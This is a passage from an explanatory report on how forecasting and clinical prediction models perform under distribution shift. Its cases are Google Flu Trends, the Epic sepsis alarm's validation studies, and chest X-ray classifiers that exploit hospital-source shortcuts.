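| Katsikopoulos and colleagues, final counts | average miss | 0.38 | 0.20 | – |
| Katsikopoulos and colleagues, first releases | average miss | 0.42 | 0.27 | – |
| Kandula and Shaman, four ordinary seasons | average squared miss | 0.38 | 0.30 | 0.22 |
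| Kandula and Shaman, 2012–13 | average squared miss | 5.75 | 0.43 | 0.62 |

The studies use different recent-count models, and squared errors can't be compared with unsquared ones, so the table's figures are comparable only within a row. Kandula and Shaman's combined model takes the last three official counts and Google's last four estimates, including the current week's, and refits the relation between them every week. In the four ordinary seasons, its squared error was 44% lower than Google's, and it also beat the official counts alone. In 2012–13, its error was nearly nine-tenths lower than Google's, but a forecast without Google's data would have done better still.

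Kandula and Shaman argue that critics judged the system against the wrong goal, since its developers had offered it as a supplement to official reporting. Their results support this for most seasons. In 2014–15, Google's last season, even the uncorrected estimates had a smaller squared error than forecasts from official counts alone (0.34 against 0.42).

### Fresh outcomes instead of causes

Neither Google Flu Trends nor the last-week rule had a causal model, but the rule coped with the swine flu pandemic and the changes to the search engine. So the failure of Google Flu Trends is weaker evidence than it seems that experience-based systems fail in novel situations because they lack a causal model. Katsikopoulos and colleagues attribute the rule's success partly to its simplicity, since a rule with nothing to fit cannot overfit.

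Castle (2021), in a *Commentary on "Transparent modelling of influenza incidence"*, replies that the rule succeeded because it adapts quickly. Suppose flu-like illness hovers around 2% of visits, with random weekly deviations of about 0.2 points, and then jumps to around 5%. A model fitted to the old level will be about three points too low every week until someone refits it. The last-week rule will be about three points too low once, and after that its errors will average zero. This is true whatever caused the jump, because the latest count already reflects every cause.

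The rule's drawback is that its forecast carries last week's random deviation into this week. In quiet times its average squared error is 0.08, compared with 0.04 for a model that has the right level. But each additional week that the fitted model stays at the old level adds about 9 to its total squared error, which is more than the extra error the rule accumulates from noise in four years.

One of Katsikopoulos and colleagues' own results supports Castle. They tried a rule that predicts the same figure as in the same week a year earlier. It is just as simple and also uses official counts, but its average error was 0.73 points, almost twice Google's, and it missed the swine flu.

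Google updated its system in 2009, 2013 and 2014, but between updates it left the relation between searches and visits fixed. The average miss after the first update was still 0.38, and Kandula and Shaman found no marked improvement in the final version. *Adaptive nowcasting of influenza outbreaks using Google searches* (2014) tested a model that constantly updates this relation. In that model, adding Google's estimates to past flu levels reduced the average miss by 16% to 53%, depending on how many weeks of data each refit used. So the searches still contained useful information, but their relation to illness had to be updated often.

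None of this shows that a causal model would have done worse. Ben Taieb and Taylor, in *On big data models for infectious disease forecasting*, note that Katsikopoulos and colleagues criticise the standard causal models of epidemics without testing the rule against any. Katsikopoulos and colleagues object that these models, which track how people move from being susceptible to infected to recovered, need figures nobody has, such as the true number of infected people. Their *Reply to commentaries on "Transparent modelling of influenza incidence"* (2022) cites an Austrian magazine's report that a simple rule based on recent trends forecast COVID-19 cases better than the government's expert team, which used several epidemic models. That is one comparison from one country. Castle says that statistical models beat epidemic models in some periods of the pandemic, and that the ranking depends on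 the stage of the outbreak.

### Where updating fails

A forecast can be updated only as fast as outcomes arrive. If outcomes take three weeks, a sudden jump leaves the last-week rule wrong for three weeks instead of one. Flu is a favourable case because the outcome is known within days and the level usually changes slowly. A parole board predicting whether a prisoner will reoffend within three years must wait three years for its first new outcome. A hospital that monitors its alarms also has to wait for outcomes, but not as long.

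Search data would be most valuable in places without timely official counts, such as single cities. But without those counts, nobody can correct the estimates or notice that they have drifted. Local estimates also seem to be less accurate. When Kandula and Shaman checked Google's estimates for individual states, they found much larger errors than for whole regions, especially in states with small populations.

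The rule also fails when cases grow steadily. If cases double every week, its forecast is always half the true number, and the error doubles each week too. Castle warns that the rule "cannot hope to forecast" in such periods. Adding last week's increase to last week's count still gives only three-quarters of the true number. For US flu, which rarely grows that fast for long, Katsikopoulos and colleagues found that allowing for trends reduced the average error only slightly.

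After a single abrupt change, any method that learns only from outcomes will get its first forecast wrong. One error matters little among hundreds of weekly forecasts, but it matters a great deal if the decision falls in that week or there is only one decision to make. The method can use Professor Glotz's missed film to improve next Friday's forecast, but only someone who knows about his broken leg can get this Friday's right. Katsikopoulos and colleagues concede that such shocks are a major challenge for accurate forecasting.

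Even when the rule is accurate, officials may not be able to do much with it. Moss, in another *Commentary on "Transparent modeling of influenza incidence"*, considers a one-week lead too short to prepare a response to an outbreak. He adds that many decisions change the epidemic itself. A government deciding whether to require masks needs one forecast with most people wearing them and one without, but the last-week rule gives the same number for both.

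## A hospital sepsis alarm in new hospitals and in the pandemic

Sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to an infection, is among the leading causes of death in US hospitals. Early treatment makes it less deadly, so even a few hours' warning can help a doctor a lot. Many hospitals therefore run software that rates each patient's risk around the clock and alerts staff when the score crosses a threshold. Hundreds of them installed the Epic Sepsis Model, which the medical records company Epic Systems released in 2018. The model was a logistic regression, like the one the pneumonia project chose. Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* reports that Epic developed and tested it on 405,000 patient encounters.

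### The test at Michigan

Wong, Otles and colleagues independently tested the sepsis model in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021). They looked back at 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan, 7% of which involved sepsis. The stays took place between December 2018 and October 2019, according to HealthDay's *Clinical Benefit of Epic Sepsis Model in Question* (2021). The model's AUROC was 0.63, which the researchers called "substantially worse" than its developer had reported.

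Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, add that at an alert threshold of 6, the model caught 33% of the sepsis cases and 12% of its alerts were correct. In 1,000 hospital stays like those in the study, about 70 patients would develop sepsis, and the alarm would sound for 23 of them and miss 47. It would also sound for about 170 patients without sepsis. These figures fit MedCity News's (2021) report that nearly a fifth of all hospitalised patients triggered an alert. MedCity News also wrote that the model classified patients correctly 63% of the time, but that misreads the AUROC. An alarm that never sounded would have classified about 93% of patients correctly, because only about 7% developed sepsis.

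Epic replied that a higher threshold, with fewer false alerts, would suit attending physicians and nurses. A higher threshold would interrupt them less often, but the alarm would miss even more sepsis cases. The AUROC would stay at 0.63, because changing the threshold doesn't change how the model ranks patients.

A more serious weakness of the comparison with Epic's own figures is that the two teams defined the onset and timing of sepsis differently, according to one of the researchers in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. He says Epic's analysis was not wrong, but he considered the billing codes it relied on imprecise and of little clinical meaning. The gap between the two results therefore reflects both the move to a new hospital and a change in what counts as a correct prediction.

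Changing the definition of sepsis can substantially change the model's measured performance. Dutta and colleagues tested a later version of the model against three common definitions, using the same scores for the same patients. The AUROC was 0.94 under the definition that the US government uses for hospital quality reporting, 0.89 under the one most common in research, and 0.85 under the one designed for public health surveillance.

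### Foresight or the doctor's own suspicion

The timing of the scores matters as much as the definition of sepsis. Suppose a doctor suspects sepsis at 11:00 and orders antibiotics. At 11:15, the order pushes the model's score above the alarm threshold. At 14:00, the patient meets the formal criteria for sepsis. A test that counts every score before 14:00 credits the model with almost three hours' warning, although the doctor already suspected sepsis when the score rose.

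The first version of the Epic model used antibiotics as an input. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) lists this among the likely reasons that the model performed poorly and that Epic's test results differed from everyone else's.

A hypothetical model that raises the alarm only for patients with an antibiotic order shows how large the effect can be. If 80% of sepsis patients have such an order before the recorded onset, and 10% of other patients ever have one, the model's AUROC is 0.85. Counting only the scores from before the order lowers its AUROC to 0.5, the same as guessing, because the model has not yet flagged anyone.

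Kamran and colleagues applied this stricter test to the first version in *Evaluation of sepsis prediction models before onset of treatment* (2024). According to Dutta and colleagues, the AUROC fell from 0.62 to 0.47 when Kamran's team kept only predictions made before treatment began. This suggests that the model's limited predictive ability came from the clinicians' actions.

An antibiotic order is a marker in the sense used earlier, because it tracks sepsis without causing it. Its link to sepsis may be stable across hospitals, since doctors everywhere give antibiotics to patients they think are septic. A model that relies on the orders could therefore pass external validation in every hospital in the country. But it would fail if doctors waited for the alarm before ordering antibiotics, because there would be no orders for the alarm to respond to. Recognizing this problem requires knowing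 how the order came to be in the record, which is a small piece of causal knowledge about the hospital, but it doesn't require a causal model of sepsis.

The stricter test can also understate a model's accuracy. Researchers often represent each hospital stay by its highest score. If they cut off a sepsis patient's record at the first order but follow a patient not suspected of sepsis until discharge, the second patient has more chances to reach a high score. If the scores were pure noise, the highest of 100 would exceed the highest of 10 about 91% of the time. Real scores change slowly, so the effect is smaller, but it can push an AUROC below 0.5. A result of 0.47 is therefore better read as no ability to predict sepsis in advance than as worse than guessing.

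### Sicker patients

COVID-19 changed the mix of hospital patients within weeks. The University of Michigan switched off its sepsis alerts in April 2020, three to four weeks after admitting its first COVID-19 patient, because nurses reported that there were too many. In *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021) checked the nurses' reports by counting alerts in four health systems from November 2019 to April 2020, with at most one alert per patient per day.

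Three weeks before the first COVID-19 case, the hospitals had 10,159 patients on an average day and 953 alerts, or 9% of patients. Three weeks after it, they had 6,634 patients and 1,363 alerts, or 21%. Part of the rise is harmless, because hospitals had cancelled planned operations and sent healthier patients away. But even if none of the absent patients would have triggered an alert, the same 953 alerts would have been only 14% of those who remained. The other 410 alerts a day must have come from patients who were sicker than usual, or whom the model scored as sicker.

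The researchers acknowledge that nobody can tell from these counts whether the model had become less accurate. More than a quarter of hospitalised patients in the first wave needed intensive care or died, so many of the extra alerts may have been right. They may still have been unhelpful, because hospitals had designed their response to sepsis alerts for bacterial infections and staff had less time for each alert.

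A study of nine hospitals in one network measured the Epic sepsis model's accuracy over more than 800,000 patient encounters from January 2020 to June 2022. According to Michigan Medicine's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors*, the model did worse in hospitals where sepsis was more common and where more patients had cancer or several illnesses at once. The researchers suggest that sepsis is hard to distinguish from very sick patients' other problems, and that such models may be most useful in hospitals with less severe cases.

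This could happen even if the model's predicted risks were accurate, because patients who are more alike are harder to rank, as in Nieboer and colleagues' simulations. Dutta and colleagues report the same pattern for the later version of the Epic model within a single hospital group. Its AUROC was 0.90 for predictions made in emergency departments, 0.82 on ordinary wards and 0.76 in intensive care, where nearly everyone has abnormal readings. They attribute the decline to this narrower range of patients.

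### The revised model

Epic released a second version in 2022. It adds up the outputs of many small decision trees instead of weighted inputs, and each hospital group can use its own past records to adjust or train it. By August 2025, Epic reported that 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using it, while more than 100 organisations still used the first version.

Wong and colleagues followed 227,091 patient encounters at four US health systems just after each had switched to the new version. The old version kept running silently, so they could compare the two on the same patients. The new version's AUROC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, and the old version's from 0.65 to 0.84. The new version performed better at every site and every threshold. When the researchers counted only scores from before the first sign that clinicians suspected sepsis (an order for antibiotics, a lactate test or a culture),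 the new version's AUROC fell only slightly, to between 0.80 and 0.90. When it caught a case, it typically did so 1.4 to 7.1 hours before the clinicians, depending on the site.

But these alerts were live, which may have made the model look more accurate than it was. Under the study's definition, a patient has sepsis only if someone orders a culture and antibiotics, so an alert that prompts those orders can help create the case it predicted. The researchers answer that sepsis rates stayed at their earlier level after the switch, and that staff had already been receiving alerts from the old version.

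Dutta and colleagues avoided the problem by hiding the scores from clinicians. They trained the revised model on about 250,000 encounters from the Mass General Brigham hospitals in 2023 and ran it on 198,494 new ones in 2024. Under the research definition of sepsis, its AUROC was 0.89. They report no loss of performance when they removed predictions made after an order for cultures or antibiotics. But that definition already dates sepsis from the first culture or antibiotic, so the check could hardly have changed the result. The 0.89 is better regarded as a before-treatment figure even without the check.

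One of their checks, which counted only predictions from before the first lactate order, did lower the AUROC, to 0.75. But a measure of how often alerts are right, averaged over thresholds, rose from 0.24 to 0.38. If the model had only lost information, both would have fallen. The more likely explanation is that this check selected sicker patients, among whom sepsis is more common and ranking patients by risk is harder.

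| Version | Patients | Scores counted until | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Michigan, 2018–19 | onset of sepsis | 0.63 |
| First | Kamran and colleagues | start of treatment | 0.47 |
| First | four health systems, 2023–25 | onset of sepsis | 0.65–0.84 |
| Revised | four health systems, 2023–25 | onset of sepsis | 0.82–0.92 |
| Revised | four health systems, 2023–25 | first sign of clinicians' suspicion | 0.80–0.90 |
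| Revised | Mass General Brigham, 2024 | first culture or antibiotic | 0.89 |
| Revised | the same, only those admitted from emergency | first culture or antibiotic | 0.75 |

Comparing the revised model's 0.89 with the 0.63 from Michigan is misleading, as the last two rows show. Two-thirds of the Mass General Brigham encounters were emergency visits that ended with the patient going home. Only 0.3% of those patients had sepsis, so they are easy to rank below the rest. The Michigan study covered hospital stays, which makes the 0.75 the closer comparison, although the definitions of sepsis still differ.

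These studies also do not show that the revised model works in new hospitals. Every site had first fitted the model to its own records, so the studies tested it on data from a later period at the same site, which is not external validation in the sense used here. Wong and colleagues say that they cannot comment on the model when it has not been fitted locally. A given score does not mean the same thing at every hospital. To catch 60% of cases, Michigan needed a threshold of 14, while Emory Healthcare in Atlanta needed one of 37. Michigan would have missed more cases if it had used Emory's threshold.

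Most of the alerts staff receive are still false. At the thresholds that caught 60% of cases, between 13% and 26% of the patients with an alert had sepsis. The 60% also leaves out some patients, because Epic advises against using scores from the first hour if a blood count is missing. At Michigan, this excluded 30% of the sepsis patients from the study. If those patients are counted as missed, the alarm caught about 42% of cases. At Mass General Brigham, a lower threshold caught 82% of cases, but it alerted staff to 21% of all patients, and only 11% of those had sepsis.

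Neither of these studies measured whether patients did better. Dutta and colleagues mention one before-and-after study of the first version, which found 44% lower odds of death from sepsis after a hospital introduced the alerts. They doubt the result because the hospital identified sepsis from billing codes and may have begun recording milder cases as sepsis.

The revised model contains no more causal knowledge than the first, so the improvement did not come from a causal model. A causal model might still do better. SepsisFinder, from the Karolinska Institute in Sweden, uses what its developers call a causal probabilistic network, and they reported an AUROC of 0.95. But they tested it only on past records, in a population where 9.7% had sepsis, and Dutta and colleagues point out that differences between patient populations make direct comparisons difficult.

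### Input alarms and estimates without outcomes

At Michigan, nurses noticed that something had changed, but software can also watch for changes. The simplest monitoring software compares the inputs of recent patients with those of earlier ones, such as the share with a fever or the average blood pressure, and raises a drift alarm when the difference exceeds a set limit. It doesn't need data on patients' outcomes, so it can raise the alarm within days. However, the alarm is useful only if changes in the inputs coincide with changes in accuracy, which they often don't.

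In an invented example, a sepsis model predicts a 20% risk of sepsis for patients with a high score and 2% for everyone else. At first, both figures are right, and 100 of 1,000 patients have a high score. In one scenario, the hospital then cancels planned operations and takes in sicker people, so that 300 of 600 patients have a high score, but the risks remain 20% and 2%. In the other, the mix of patients stays the same, but a new infection causes sepsis without the usual signs, which raises the risk in the low-score group from 2% to 6%.

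| | At first | Sicker patients, same risks | Same inputs, changed risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with a high score | 100 of 1,000 | 300 of 600 | 100 of 1,000 |
| Input alarm | silent | sounds | silent |
| Sepsis cases the model predicts | 38 | 66 | 38 |
| Actual sepsis cases | 38 | 66 | 74 |
| AUROC estimated without outcomes | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.72 |
| Actual AUROC | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.59 |

When patients are sicker, the alarm goes off even though every prediction is still right. The hospital may still want to know, because it now has three times as many alerts to handle, but it has no reason to change the model. When the new infection arrives, the model misses nearly three-quarters of the cases, and the alarm does not go off because the inputs haven't changed. No refinement of the alarm would fix this, so the hospital finds out when it counts the sepsis cases.

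Elayan, Sperrin and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting for case-mix shift when developing clinical prediction models*, explain why a new mix of patients can still make a model somewhat less accurate, even if the risk for each kind of patient stays the same. Models are only approximately right, and they tend to be most accurate for the kinds of patient that were common in their training data. A new mix can include more of the patients for whom the model's predictions were already poor.

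Another kind of monitoring estimates accuracy before any outcomes are known, as with the estimated AUROC in the table. One method assumes that the predicted risks are correct. Adding them up then gives the expected number of cases, and the benchmark used for Nieboer and colleagues' simulated patients gives the expected AUROC. Because the method relies on that assumption, it cannot detect when the predicted risks have become wrong.

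Another method goes back to old patients whose outcomes are known and gives each one the weight

share of such patients now ÷ share of such patients then.

In the example with sicker patients, each old high-score patient counts five times and each of the others about 0.56 times. The model's weighted accuracy on the old patients then estimates its accuracy on the new ones. This works even if the model's predictions are wrong, provided that the relation between inputs and outcomes has stayed the same and the old records include every kind of patient now arriving. For the new infection, all the weights would be 1, so the estimate would be as wrong as before.

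Elayan and colleagues use weights of this kind to refit models rather than to monitor them. Using records of 166,394 Swedish heart attack patients, they found that reweighted old cases helped when recent cases were scarce. With enough recent cases, a model fitted to those alone did about as well or slightly better.

### A change of coding system

Some changes affect both the inputs and their relation to the outcome, and an input alarm can then be a fair guide. Fernández-Narro, Ferri and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Characterization of Temporal Dataset Shifts as an Early Indicator*, studied such a case in MIMIC-IV, a public database of records from a hospital in Boston. They used 239,246 admissions from 2008 to 2019, in which 2.9% of patients died. For each year, they trained models to predict death in hospital from the patient's age, sex, ethnic group, and diagnosis and procedure codes.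 They tested each year's models on every other year.

In 2015, US hospitals switched from a coding system with about 13,000 diagnosis codes to one with 68,000. The researchers grouped the codes of both systems into common chapters, but some conditions still moved to a different chapter after the switch. The models did best when they were trained and tested on years on the same side of the switch. A method that used only the distribution of the inputs, without any model, also divided the years into an earlier and a later group at almost the same point. The match between the two groupings was statistically significant for nearly every performance measure.

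The result is less general than the significance tests suggest. The tests treat the 12 years as independent, but neighbouring years resemble each other, and two series that each change once near the middle will match regardless of what changed them, so this is evidence from one event. The database also disguises its dates, which makes the year of each admission uncertain by one year. Because the researchers grouped all the years in hindsight, they did not show that the alarm would have sounded before the models got worse, despite the phrase "early indicator" in the title. A hospital manager would also have had little need for an early warning, because the date of the switch was known in advance.

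### Tracking outcomes after launch

The direct way to monitor a model is to wait for outcomes and recalculate its AUROC and calibration every month. In *Validation is not enough*, Kopanitsa (2026) did this for four systems in a large Russian healthcare organisation over 18 to 24 months, without any changes to the models or their thresholds. One of the four systems was a sepsis alarm that made 410,000 predictions for 26,000 patients.

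Its AUROC was 0.80 before launch, 0.79 in the first six months and 0.75 after that. Its calibration deteriorated earlier, which the study measures mainly by the calibration slope. The slope compares differences in predicted risk with differences in actual risk. It should be 1, and a lower value means the predictions are too extreme. The sepsis alarm's slope fell from 0.99 to 0.86 in the first six months and then to 0.69. At 0.69, if one patient's predicted odds of sepsis are ten times another's, the actual odds are only about five times as high. Someone watching only the AUROC would have seen almost no change in the first six months. Dutta and colleagues tracked the AUROC weekly for less than six months and found no drift, but they could have missed a slow decline like this one.

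In the Russian data, calibration worsened as more inputs, such as recent vital signs or pending laboratory results, were missing or late when the model made its predictions. Changes in patient demographics had little to do with it. If the finding holds up elsewhere, it is useful because a hospital can count missing inputs immediately, whereas it learned whether a patient had sepsis only 3 to 14 days later. For the other systems, the wait was up to eight weeks.

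But with so few months per system, there is only weak evidence that missing inputs were a cause. Two quantities that drift steadily in one direction will correlate even if neither affects the other. The main analysis includes a term for the passage of time, which reduces this problem, and Kopanitsa describes the results as associations only. The study also excluded systems that their owners had retrained or adjusted, so its results describe models that nobody maintained.

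Tracking outcomes also assumes that the alarm hasn't changed them, and Kopanitsa warns that early treatment after an alert can change them. The sepsis alarm's calibration intercept fell from about zero to −0.41, which usually means predicted risks have become too high on average. Missing data could cause this, and so could doctors preventing some of the predicted cases. Running the alarm silently, as Mass General Brigham did before deciding whether to use it, helps distinguish these explanations because doctors don't see the alerts. Wong and colleagues would have liked to test both versions silently at their four sites, but the hospitals already relied on the alerts for patient care.

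## X-ray and ECG classifiers away from the hospitals that trained them

Researchers who suspected that the sepsis model relied on antibiotic orders could find antibiotics on its list of inputs. A neural network that reads X-rays receives a grid of pixels instead of a list of named inputs. It can use anything that affects the image as a marker, including the make of the scanner and how a technician positioned the patient.

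Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, tested such networks on X-rays from hospitals that had supplied none of their training data. As far as they knew, nobody had done this for X-ray networks. They had 112,120 chest X-rays from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center, 42,396 from Mount Sinai Hospital and 3,807 from a hospital network in Indiana. They trained one network on NIH images, one on Mount Sinai images and one on both, and used the Indiana images only for testing. The table gives each network's AUROC for pneumonia.

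| Trained on | NIH patients | Mount Sinai patients | Both together | Indiana patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

The network that scored 0.931 on the pooled patients scores only 0.733 and 0.805 when it ranks each hospital's patients separately, about the same as the networks trained on one hospital. Pooling adds pairs with one patient from each hospital, and these are easy to rank because 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images showed pneumonia and only 1.2% of the NIH images did. Mount Sinai supplied about 91% of the images with pneumonia but only 20% of those without it, so ranking every Mount Sinai patient above every NIH patient, without using the X-rays, gives an AUROC of 0.861.

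Zech and colleagues report the drop from 0.931 to 0.815 in Indiana as a failure to generalise. But the 0.931 overstated how well the classifier detects pneumonia, because knowing which hospital an image came from raised the score. That knowledge can't help in Indiana, where all the images come from one hospital network, so the fair comparison is with the classifier's scores at each of the other two sites, 0.733 and 0.805. It did better in Indiana than at either, although only 39 Indiana images showed pneumonia, so the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.745 to 0.885.

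### Naming the hospital from the image

To use the difference between hospitals, a network has to recognise where an image comes from. Zech and colleagues trained another network to do only that. It identified the source of 22,050 of 22,062 NIH images (99.95%), 8,386 of 8,388 Mount Sinai images (99.98%) and 737 of 771 Indiana images (95.6%). The metal token that technicians place in the corner of the image to mark left or right was a strong clue, but covering it would not have solved the problem, because when the researchers divided NIH images into 49 regions, an average of 36 were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty.

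The problem also exists inside a single hospital. A network identified whether each of 6,254 portable X-rays from Mount Sinai came from the wards or the emergency department, without error. The two departments used machines from different manufacturers, and the emergency department's images had inverted colours, which the team noticed only when they inspected the images by hand. Pneumonia was more common on the wards (41% against 33%), so a network built for Mount Sinai alone could still use the department to predict pneumonia, and doing so would raise its score on a held-out test there.

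Predicting an image's source shows that the image contains this information, but not that a pneumonia network uses it. To test whether one does, Zech and colleagues put together five sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital. The overall pneumonia rate was 5% in every set, and only the split of cases between the hospitals changed. The "hospital alone" column below follows from the two hospitals' pneumonia rates.

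| Pneumonia rate, Mount Sinai and NIH | AUROC from hospital alone | Network, same two hospitals | Network, Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% and 9.9% | 0.76 | 0.849 | 0.683 |
| 1% and 9% | 0.71 | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 5% and 5% | 0.50 | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 9% and 1% | 0.71 | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 9.9% and 0.1% | 0.76 | 0.899 | 0.641 |

This is the study's best evidence because the researchers changed the suspected cause themselves. When the pneumonia rates were equal, the network did as well in Indiana as at the hospitals that trained it. When nearly all the pneumonia cases came from Mount Sinai, its AUROC rose by 0.16 at those hospitals and fell by 0.09 in Indiana. The size of that fall is uncertain because there were few Indiana cases, but the network did worse there after training on each of the four unequal sets than after training on the equal one.

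Avoiding the shortcut therefore required no causal model of pneumonia. Someone only had to know that the difference in rates was specific to these two hospitals, and even it out. Yet the network trained on all the images from both hospitals, with their very unequal rates, scored 0.815 in Indiana, well above the 0.732 of the network trained with equal rates. The higher-scoring network had more than seven times as many images to learn from, so discarding data to remove the shortcut may have done more harm than good.

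### Positives from one place and negatives from another

Early datasets for detecting COVID-19 had the same fault in nearly its most extreme form. Researchers had few X-rays of COVID-19 patients in early 2020, so many of them combined a new collection of positive images with an old collection of negative ones. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) rebuilt a dataset of this kind. The negatives were the NIH images that Zech had used, from a single hospital. The positives came from a collection of 408 images that volunteers had gathered from figures in scientific papers and from websites.

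If every positive image comes from collection A and every negative from collection B, the labels for source and COVID-19 are identical. A network can then classify every training image correctly by recognising its collection, and nothing in the training data favours recognising the disease instead. Methods that force a network to ignore the source of its images can't help here, because removing everything that identifies the source would also remove everything that identifies the disease. Janizek, quoted by his university's computer science school (Allen School, 2021), calls this overlap of source and disease "worst-case confounding".

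DeGrave and colleagues also built a dataset that looked safer because its positives and negatives both came from the region around Valencia in Spain. They trained networks on each dataset, following the approach of the published COVID-19 detectors, and tested them on both. The AUROCs were about 0.99 on held-out images from the same dataset and between 0.70 and 0.76 on the other dataset. The Valencia networks did no better than the others, probably because their negatives came from one hospital and their positives came from several hospitals in a different period.

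DeGrave and colleagues describe this as losing half of the predictive performance, which is correct if performance is measured from 0.5, the level of chance. The Allen School's summary that accuracy "was reduced by half" makes it sound as if the networks had no skill left. The fall was still very large. By comparison, Borra, Dey and colleagues (2026), in *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging*, cite a study of prostate scans from 13 European centres in which models lost an average of 0.05 on images from another manufacturer's scanners or another scanning protocol.

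External validation can show that performance fell, but a fall can have several causes, as the simulated patients with a single risk factor showed. DeGrave and colleagues checked two other explanations. Their network might have been too complex, so they tried simpler models, including a logistic regression, and found the same gap. The definition of "positive" might also have differed between the datasets. Images chosen for a scientific paper probably show clear signs of disease, whereas the Valencia labels came from laboratory tests, and a patient can test positive and have clear lungs. The gap remained when the researchers counted a Valencia image as positive only if a radiologist had seen signs of COVID-19.

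They then used saliency maps, which colour each pixel by its influence on the network's answer. The maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but they also highlighted features that radiologists don't normally use to assess COVID-19: the left-right markers, arrows that researchers had drawn on the images for their papers, the edges and bottom corners of the picture, the diaphragm and the outline of the heart.

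Few patients can have been harmed. DeGrave told the Allen School that clinical use of such networks was probably "rare or nonexistent", since doctors had a laboratory test. At least one, COVID-Net, reached several hospitals, but possibly only for research. In Physics World's *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*, he and Janizek recommend that every hospital in a study supply both positive and negative cases. An X-ray's source then no longer perfectly predicts disease, but a weaker link can remain inside each hospital, as it did with the two departments at Mount Sinai.

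### Changing one thing in the picture

A saliency map shows which parts of an image a network's output is sensitive to, but not what the output would be if those parts were different. To test this, DeGrave and colleagues swapped the left-right markers between one COVID-19-positive image and one negative image. The negative image's predicted probability of COVID-19 rose from about one in a million to about 50%. The positive image's log-odds fell from 10.0 to 4.4, which still left its probability at nearly 99%.

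Any edit might change a network's output, so the team also swapped 1,000 random patches the same size as the marker. None lowered the positive image's score as much as swapping the marker did, and only four raised the negative image's score more. In another test, the team moved a patient's shoulders to the top corners of a negative image, where shoulders tended to appear in positive images. The predicted probability rose from about 0.0013% to a little under 1%.

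Editing a feature in an image is the most direct way to test whether a classifier relies on it, but someone has to suspect that feature first. A large effect in a few images also doesn't show how much of the classifier's AUROC depends on the feature.

The team also tried to find what the COVID-19 detectors relied on without having to suspect a particular feature first. They trained a second network to turn negative X-rays into convincing positive ones, and the reverse. This network altered the left-right markers and the image borders, and it also made the lungs cloudier or clearer, as a radiologist would expect. The detectors usually assigned the altered images to the other class, so the alterations included most of what the detectors used. But because the lungs and markers changed together, this test can't show which of them was responsible.

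*Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* (2023) describes a way to test a dataset, rather than a model, for shortcuts. Its "shortcut detectives" are networks that respond only to a single property, such as the sharpness or contrast of an image. If such a network can separate positives from negatives, the dataset contains that shortcut, and any model trained on the dataset could have learned to use it. Sharpness and contrast were each enough to separate the two groups in COVIDx, an early public dataset, but not in three datasets put together by medical professionals, one of which came from the Valencia image bank. This doesn't contradict DeGrave and colleagues, who had combined Valencia's positives with negatives from a different collection, and whose networks could also have used markers and posture.

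### Balancing the suspected feature

Suppose a network is meant to detect a pneumothorax, air that has leaked into the chest and collapsed a lung. Doctors treat it with a chest drain, which shows clearly on an X-ray. Zech and colleagues mention that many of the NIH's positive images show one. Say 80% of the positives and 5% of the negatives have a drain. A network that detects only drains then has an AUROC of 0.875. In a test set where half of the positives and half of the negatives have a drain, its AUROC is 0.5.

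A balanced test set therefore measures how much of a score depends on the feature, which an edited image can't do. Ranking each hospital's patients separately, as in the first table, and the matching that lowered the hip-fracture classifier's score to 0.52 are versions of the same test. The test works only if somebody has recorded the feature and there are enough unusual cases, such as healthy people with a chest drain.

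A good model may have reason to use the suspected feature, which each of these tests treats as something to ignore. Age, for example, leaves traces throughout a chest X-ray and also affects the risk of many diseases. Brown, Tomasev and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing*, addressed this by training many versions of a model that had a second task, predicting the patient's age. They rewarded or penalised success at that task to make the model encode age more strongly or more weakly, and measured how its performance on patients of different ages changed.

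If the performance gap between age groups grows steadily as the model encodes age more strongly, the model's use of age is probably causing the gap. If the gap stays the same, something else explains it, perhaps harder cases or worse images in one group. Brown and colleagues applied the method to chest X-rays and skin conditions, and found instances where a shortcut did not cause the unequal performance. Without the test, developers might have removed age from those models without narrowing the gap. The method requires retraining the model many times, so a hospital can't use it on a finished product it has bought.

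### Shortcuts that travel

Like a sepsis alarm that relies on antibiotic orders, the drain detector would pass external validation almost anywhere. It would fail in the emergency department, where patients have not had treatment yet and a missed diagnosis matters most. Zech and colleagues make the same point about portable scanners, which staff use for patients too ill to move. A network that associates portable images with pneumonia may generalise well and still give doctors no information they lacked when they ordered the scan.

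An external dataset exposes a shortcut only if the marker has a different relationship to the disease there. In the COVID-19 datasets, the direction of the X-ray could be such a marker. Most chest X-rays pass from back to front, but technicians often take them from front to back when patients are weaker. In the Valencia data, 58% of the positive images were front-to-back, compared with 5% of the negatives. In the other dataset, front-to-back images made up 26% of the positives and 40% of the negatives. A network that had learned in Valencia to associate front-to-back images with COVID-19 would therefore have a lower AUROC on the other dataset. If the team had chosen a third hospital where the sickest patients also had front-to-back images, the same association would have improved the network's predictions.

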